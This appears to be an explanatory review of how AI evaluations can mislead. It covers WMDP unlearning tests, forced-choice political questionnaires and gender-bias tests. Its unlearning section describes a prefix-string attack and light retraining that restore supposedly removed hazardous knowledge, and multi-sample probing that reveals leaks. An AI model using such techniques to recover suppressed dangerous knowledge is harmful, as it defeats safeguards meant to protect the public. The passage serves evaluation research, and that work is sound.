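The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in 2024, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. According to *ICCU* (2026), 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about computer security and 408 about chemistry. Ho and Berg find that the questions often resemble those in a science quiz, possibly because the designers built the benchmark to support "unlearning", or training a model to lose particular knowledge. WMDP stopped being useful as a warning sign once nearly every strong model did well on it. In early 2025, OpenAI's models scored between 83% and 90% on the biology questions, and the Astra card no longer lists WMDP among its tests.

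Researchers still use WMDP to test unlearning, and they treat a drop in accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing as success. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) states that lower accuracy indicates stronger unlearning because the model is less able to recall the knowledge. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) interprets the scores in the same way. Researchers who read the scores this way infer from a model's wrong choices that it cannot write the same content. If they are mistaken, a developer may release a model that can still write dangerous content, believing that the knowledge is gone.

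A model's score on a choice test can drop even though most of the knowledge remains. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Unlearning lowered its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Researchers then trained it on five examples of material it was supposed to keep, and its accuracy rose to 62.4%. Five examples can hardly have taught the model that much biology, so unlearning had probably blocked the knowledge instead of removing it.

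The score can also rise without the model recovering any knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors who appeared in no text when the model was released. Its accuracy then improved on questions about other invented authors. The training questions contained no facts about those other authors, so the model presumably learned clues from how the questions and options were written. But it was trained on 100 to 500 questions, which give a model far more opportunity to learn such clues than five examples do.

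Whether a model appears to have lost knowledge can even depend on how the tester reads its choice. Feng and colleagues tried an attack that searches for a string of text to put before every question to bring back the lost knowledge. The attack restored nearly all of the original accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but helped very little when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. They recommend that tests of unlearning cover more of the ways people use models, including open-ended writing.

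Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested written answers as well as choices. For WMDP, they compared the probabilities of the answer letters and also had a second model grade free answers from 1 to 3 for how much hazardous knowledge they revealed. They drew many answers to each question instead of taking only the most probable one, and measured the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. In the simplest case, where each answer either leaks the knowledge or doesn't, and leaks it with probability p:

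leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one answer in a hundred leaks the knowledge, a single attempt will almost always look safe, but the chance of at least one leak in 64 attempts is 47%. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that models treated with almost all existing methods leaked knowledge on WMDP and two other benchmarks. Their rankings of the methods mostly stayed the same whether they sampled many answers or took only the most probable one, so a single answer was a fair way to compare methods, though a poor way to tell whether a model was safe.

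Leak@k can't fall as k, the number of attempts, grows, and some apparent leaks are lucky guesses. One test question was which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. Three models that had undergone unlearning each gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 attempts, but so did a comparison model retrained without the material. The number of leaks therefore means little until the tester subtracts the number expected from a model that never learned the answers.

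WMDP's own questions also make a score of 25% a poor target. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether long keywords from each correct answer appeared in the texts that researchers usually try to make models forget. At least one appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A method that removed only the knowledge in those texts should therefore leave a model able to answer many of the questions.

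*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people judged 20 of 128 sampled computer security questions to test harmless knowledge, such as which program compresses files. A model that guessed on the hazardous questions would score about 30% if it kept its original 58% accuracy on the harmless ones, and 37% if it got them all right. A model that scores 25% has probably lost some harmless knowledge too, or has become worse at picking answers.

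### Opinions when nobody forces a choice

Most models can write an essay for or against higher taxes when asked, so their ability to express opinions is rarely in doubt. The concern is their disposition, because a model used by millions of people may lean one way without being asked to. Declining to take a side is therefore part of what an opinion test is meant to measure, whereas a refusal interferes with a test of dangerous knowledge.

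Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". The answers range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

When the researchers showed ten models the options but didn't insist on an answer, every model often failed to choose one. Four models never chose, and even the most compliant model chose an option for only 75.8% of the propositions. In 95% of a sample of 100 replies without a valid choice, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice excludes these replies, although they may be just what a user would see.

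Responses also depended on how the prompt forced a choice. Adding "or I will lose my job" made some models comply but made Llama 2 models stop answering, and the two GPT-4 models hardly ever complied with any version. Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14.

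The researchers then had these two models write opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts about the same propositions. GPT-4 classified the position each text took, and its classifications matched those of human readers on at least 99% of a sample. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed with the proposition in the choice test but mostly disagreed with it when writing. The reverse never happened.

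This one-sided pattern suggests that the formats influenced the answers, perhaps because the models tended to accept a proposition when choosing and to argue against it when writing. Röttger and colleagues report that most of the changes moved the models towards right-wing and libertarian positions. But if every change is from agreement to disagreement, its political direction depends on how the propositions are worded. A model that stops agreeing with a proposition seems to move right only if the proposition is left-wing.

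The researchers told the models to take a clear stance, so the written texts still don't show what models write without that instruction. The positions also varied with the type of text, so the writing did not reveal a stable opinion that the choice test had missed. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people are likely to use them, varying the prompts, and limiting claims to the setting tested.

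These results come from models available in early 2024, but the questionnaire remains in use. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still forces models to choose, arguing that this makes large comparisons practical and that other tests find leanings in the same direction. It draws conclusions only about positions on the questionnaire, not about unconstrained political reasoning. This limit is reasonable because agreement between several questionnaires would not show that a model's essays lean the same way.

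### Bias in stories and exercises

Standard tests of bias, too, may measure something other than what users encounter. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested whether seven models associate occupations with a gender. It used three standard tests, which use short prompts without a realistic context, and three writing tasks: bedtime stories for children, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English.

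The standard tests did not predict bias in the written texts. The model that scored as least biased on the tests was also the least biased in writing only as often as expected by chance, which is about one time in seven if there is a single best model. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but a developer who uses a standard test to pick the least biased model for writing stories needs a strong correlation.

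A choice test could overstate or understate the bias in a model's stories. A model that always picks "he" over "she" for an engineer may still write balanced stories if it has learned to vary its characters. Another model may have learned to give neutral answers to questions that look like bias tests, but make every nurse in its stories a woman. The test would then miss the bias in what the model writes by default, although the model could write balanced stories if asked.
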